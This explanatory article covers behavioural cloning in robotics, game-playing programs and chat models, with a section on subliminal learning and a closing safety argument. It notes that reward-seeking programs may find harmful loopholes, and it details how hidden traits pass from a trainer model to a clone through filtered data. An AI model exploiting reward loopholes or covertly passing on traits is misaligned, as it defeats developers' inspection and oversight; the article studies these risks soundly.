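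Offline methods have difficulty partly because they must estimate the value of actions nobody recorded, and the recordings contain nothing to correct an estimate that is too high. People also rely on memory, which probably adds to the problem because the offline methods BCQ and CQL did not use earlier observations.

A later approach avoids searching for unrecorded actions. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used rewards to label the recorded actions, then fitted the policy by supervised learning. The robot loses one point per step until it succeeds, and a failed run ends with a large penalty. A second network, the value function V, predicts the total still to come. The *advantage* of a stretch of N steps is

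A = (rewards during the N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before).

If the network predicts success in 100 steps, and ten steps later predicts it in 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps further along than predicted. During training, the policy's input includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise, while in use the policy receives "Advantage: positive".

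Amin and colleagues found that a policy pre-trained with these labels and then fine-tuned on good demonstrations outperformed one trained throughout by ordinary cloning. They also tried a common alternative, weighting each recorded action by its advantage, which produced a policy that folded laundry fairly reliably but much more slowly. They attribute this kind of weakness to the weighting, which largely ignores much of the data. Using recorded rewards can therefore improve on plain cloning even on real robots, though this evidence comes from one company's tasks and very large data collection.

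### Cloning before practice: Go and StarCraft

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began as a clone. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. The network predicted the player's next move correctly 57% of the time.

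A copy of the cloned network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training strengthened the moves that led to wins. The new network beat the original clone in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program, without looking ahead.

AlphaGo still used the clone to suggest moves as it searched through possible continuations, because the search worked better with the clone's suggestions than with the stronger network's. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The stronger network generated games for training another network to estimate who was winning.

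A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Cloning is more valuable when random practice almost never succeeds. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player has an enormous number of possible actions at each moment. According to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), the clone that AlphaStar started from was better than 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.8%, while penalising the policy throughout for moving too far from the clone.

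### Cloning before feedback: chat models

Supervised fine-tuning of a chat model is behavioural cloning with words as actions. It teaches the model to answer a question rather than, for example, continue with more questions. But log loss penalises every departure from the written answer, whether it is a harmless synonym or a false statement.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared clones with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The clones learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Other people then compared pairs of summaries, and a *reward model* learned to predict which one they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the clones to earn higher scores from the reward model.

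Judges preferred a large clone's summaries to those its trainers wrote 43% of the time, so the clone was somewhat worse than its trainers. A model a tenth the size, after training on feedback, was preferred 61% of the time. Recognising a good summary is often easier than writing one, so feedback can teach a model to write better summaries than demonstrations can.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same stages for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The cloning stage used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. People preferred the final model, with 1.3 billion weights, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. This comparison measures the combined effect of cloning and feedback, since the original GPT-3 was trained with neither.

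Both teams subtracted a penalty from the reward:

total = r − β × log(π(answer) / π_clone(answer)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and β sets how heavily the model is penalised for making an answer much more probable than the clone would. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. When Stiennon and colleagues let their model move too far from the clone, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

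### Cloning before practice on real robots

Amin and colleagues also began with cloning. After the policy had learned a task from demonstrations, the robots attempted it, and people marked each attempt as a success or failure. The team retrained the value function and the policy on all the recordings, including operators' corrections, which it automatically labelled as positive. The team could then repeat the cycle.

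To measure the effect of practice alone, the team had the robots fold T-shirts and shorts without corrections, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Successes per hour rose by 50% overall, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. In another test, a robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the original policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

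Amin and colleagues write that the corrections, by contrast, help with large mistakes and with finding solutions, but that people can't reliably improve subtler things, such as speed, by intervening. A box-assembly task used both kinds of data, and its output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a more targeted method, in which the company kept the large policy fixed and trained a small network to adjust the policy's actions. The company trained this network only on the most delicate part of a task, such as pushing an Ethernet plug into its socket. The network receives the large policy's proposed action as an input, and a penalty keeps its own action close to that proposal.

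On the plug task, the original policy took a median of 228 time steps, human operators took 146, and the trained policy took 66. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than any of the demonstrations. Training required 15 minutes of recorded practice, but the whole session lasted two hours because the equipment had to be reset between attempts. *RL Token* (2026) explains that hesitant contact tends to make the plug catch on the edge of the socket. The operators' caution may therefore have been a fault worth removing.

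Practice is not always worthwhile. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists slow trials, burdensome resets, wear and danger among the drawbacks of practice on real robots, and recommends it only if feedback can address the policy's weaknesses. Many developers still improve their robots mainly through better demonstrations. Physical Intelligence reports in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that its partners all followed much the same routine. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it, and used its failures to decide what to record next.

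### When the trainer is a model

The trainer can itself be a policy that improved through practice. π0.7 learned partly from recorded runs of the specialised π\*0.6 policies. Ai and colleagues report that this single policy roughly matched the specialists on their own tasks and completed more runs per hour than they did when folding varied laundry and building boxes. A version trained without recordings of robots acting on their own did worse. Cloning was thus used both as the first stage and, later, to combine several policies' skills in one.

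Language-model developers do the same when they train one model on another's answers. A model can produce far more examples than a person, but it may also pass on traits that nobody notices in them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the best-known case, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. It works like this:

1. Instruct a language model to love cats.
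2. Have this trainer continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the number lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the second model for its favourite animal.

The clone names cats more often than before, even though no cats appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues called this effect *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the trainer and the clone derive from the same model.

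*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the trainer's internal numbers in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the digits it writes. A clone built on the same model can reproduce those digits by learning nearly the same shift, which also gives it the love of cats. In the paper's experiments, removing this direction while the trainer wrote its data nearly eliminated the effect. Adding the direction without any instruction was enough to pass on a trait.

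The effect is fragile in small open models. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned most of their clones with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The love of cats transferred best at rank 8, and the love of eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

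The clone also reproduced its trainer's traits more often when the prompt contained text familiar from training. One clone learned from a wolf-loving trainer, and its training prompts opened with a standard line telling it that it was Qwen, the model it was built on. When the test used the same line, the clone named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the line instead told it that it was ChatGPT, it named wolves in at most 19.9%.

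Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA's settings. That seems too broad, because Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Other tests in 2026 found the effect outside number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the trainer's preferences for animals passed to the clone through paraphrases of ordinary text, despite strict filtering. The effect was strong for two of the five animals, weak for two and absent for one, and the paper can't rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a clone may pick up a related trait, such as a preference for a different colour, instead of the trainer's own.

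A trait can even spread without any text from the model that has it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model only scored another's answers, yet some of its preference passed through the scores. This transfer did not appear when the two were built on different models. Removing suspicious text may therefore not be enough, and a trainer unrelated to the clone is probably safer.

### The safety case for copying

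Behavioural cloning does not take outcomes into account, which also has an advantage. A program that pursues a reward may find a harmful way to earn it that nobody thought to forbid. A clone has no such incentive, and if it copies well, it will rarely do anything its trainer would not do.

Foster and colleagues' argument about complete runs makes this more precise. The two runs match until the clone's first departure, so for any event

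P(event with the clone) ≤ P(event with the trainer) + P(the clone departs during the run).

This holds for every event at once, including accidents nobody has imagined. But the guarantee can be weak. If the trainer crashes in one run in 100,000 and the clone departs from the trainer in 1% of runs, the formula allows a crash rate of about 1%, a thousand times the trainer's. Most departures are harmless, so the real rate may be much lower, but using the formula to rule out a rare disaster requires departures to be about as rare.

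Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed a more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It considers several policies the trainer might be following and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the trainer to act. Suppose three plausible policies brake with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and otherwise accelerate. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If one of the three is the trainer's real policy, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the trainer would be.

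They proved that if an event is unlikely when the trainer acts, there is an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts, and that the imitator's requests for help become rare. The result covers settings that never reset, where one early mistake could change everything that follows. But the trainer has to remain available, and the trainer's real policy has to be among the candidates the imitator considers. Developers are far from being able to track all plausible policies with large networks, so they would need an approximation, which would not have the same guarantee.

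Even a perfect clone is only as safe as its trainer. A clone of a careless driver can endanger more people than the driver does, because it may run in thousands of cars and make the same mistake in all of them. If the trainer is a language model, it may have faults that inspecting its answers doesn't reveal.

Later training on rewards weakens the case further, because its purpose is to change what the clone does. A penalty for moving away from the clone limits this only up to a point. In the standard form that Amin and colleagues cite, the best policy under such a penalty is proportional to

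π_clone(a | o) × exp(A/β),

where A is the action's advantage and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the clone would take an action once in a thousand times, and its advantage is 7β while the alternatives have none. The exponential multiplies its weight by about 1,100, so the new policy takes it more than half the time. If the reward is right, this is how a robot learns to insert a plug faster than any person has shown it. If the reward is wrong, the same calculation makes a rare and harmful action common.

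Cloning a policy that has already trained on rewards doesn't restore the original guarantee that staying close to the demonstrations means staying close to what a person would do. π0.7, for example, copies runs by such policies.
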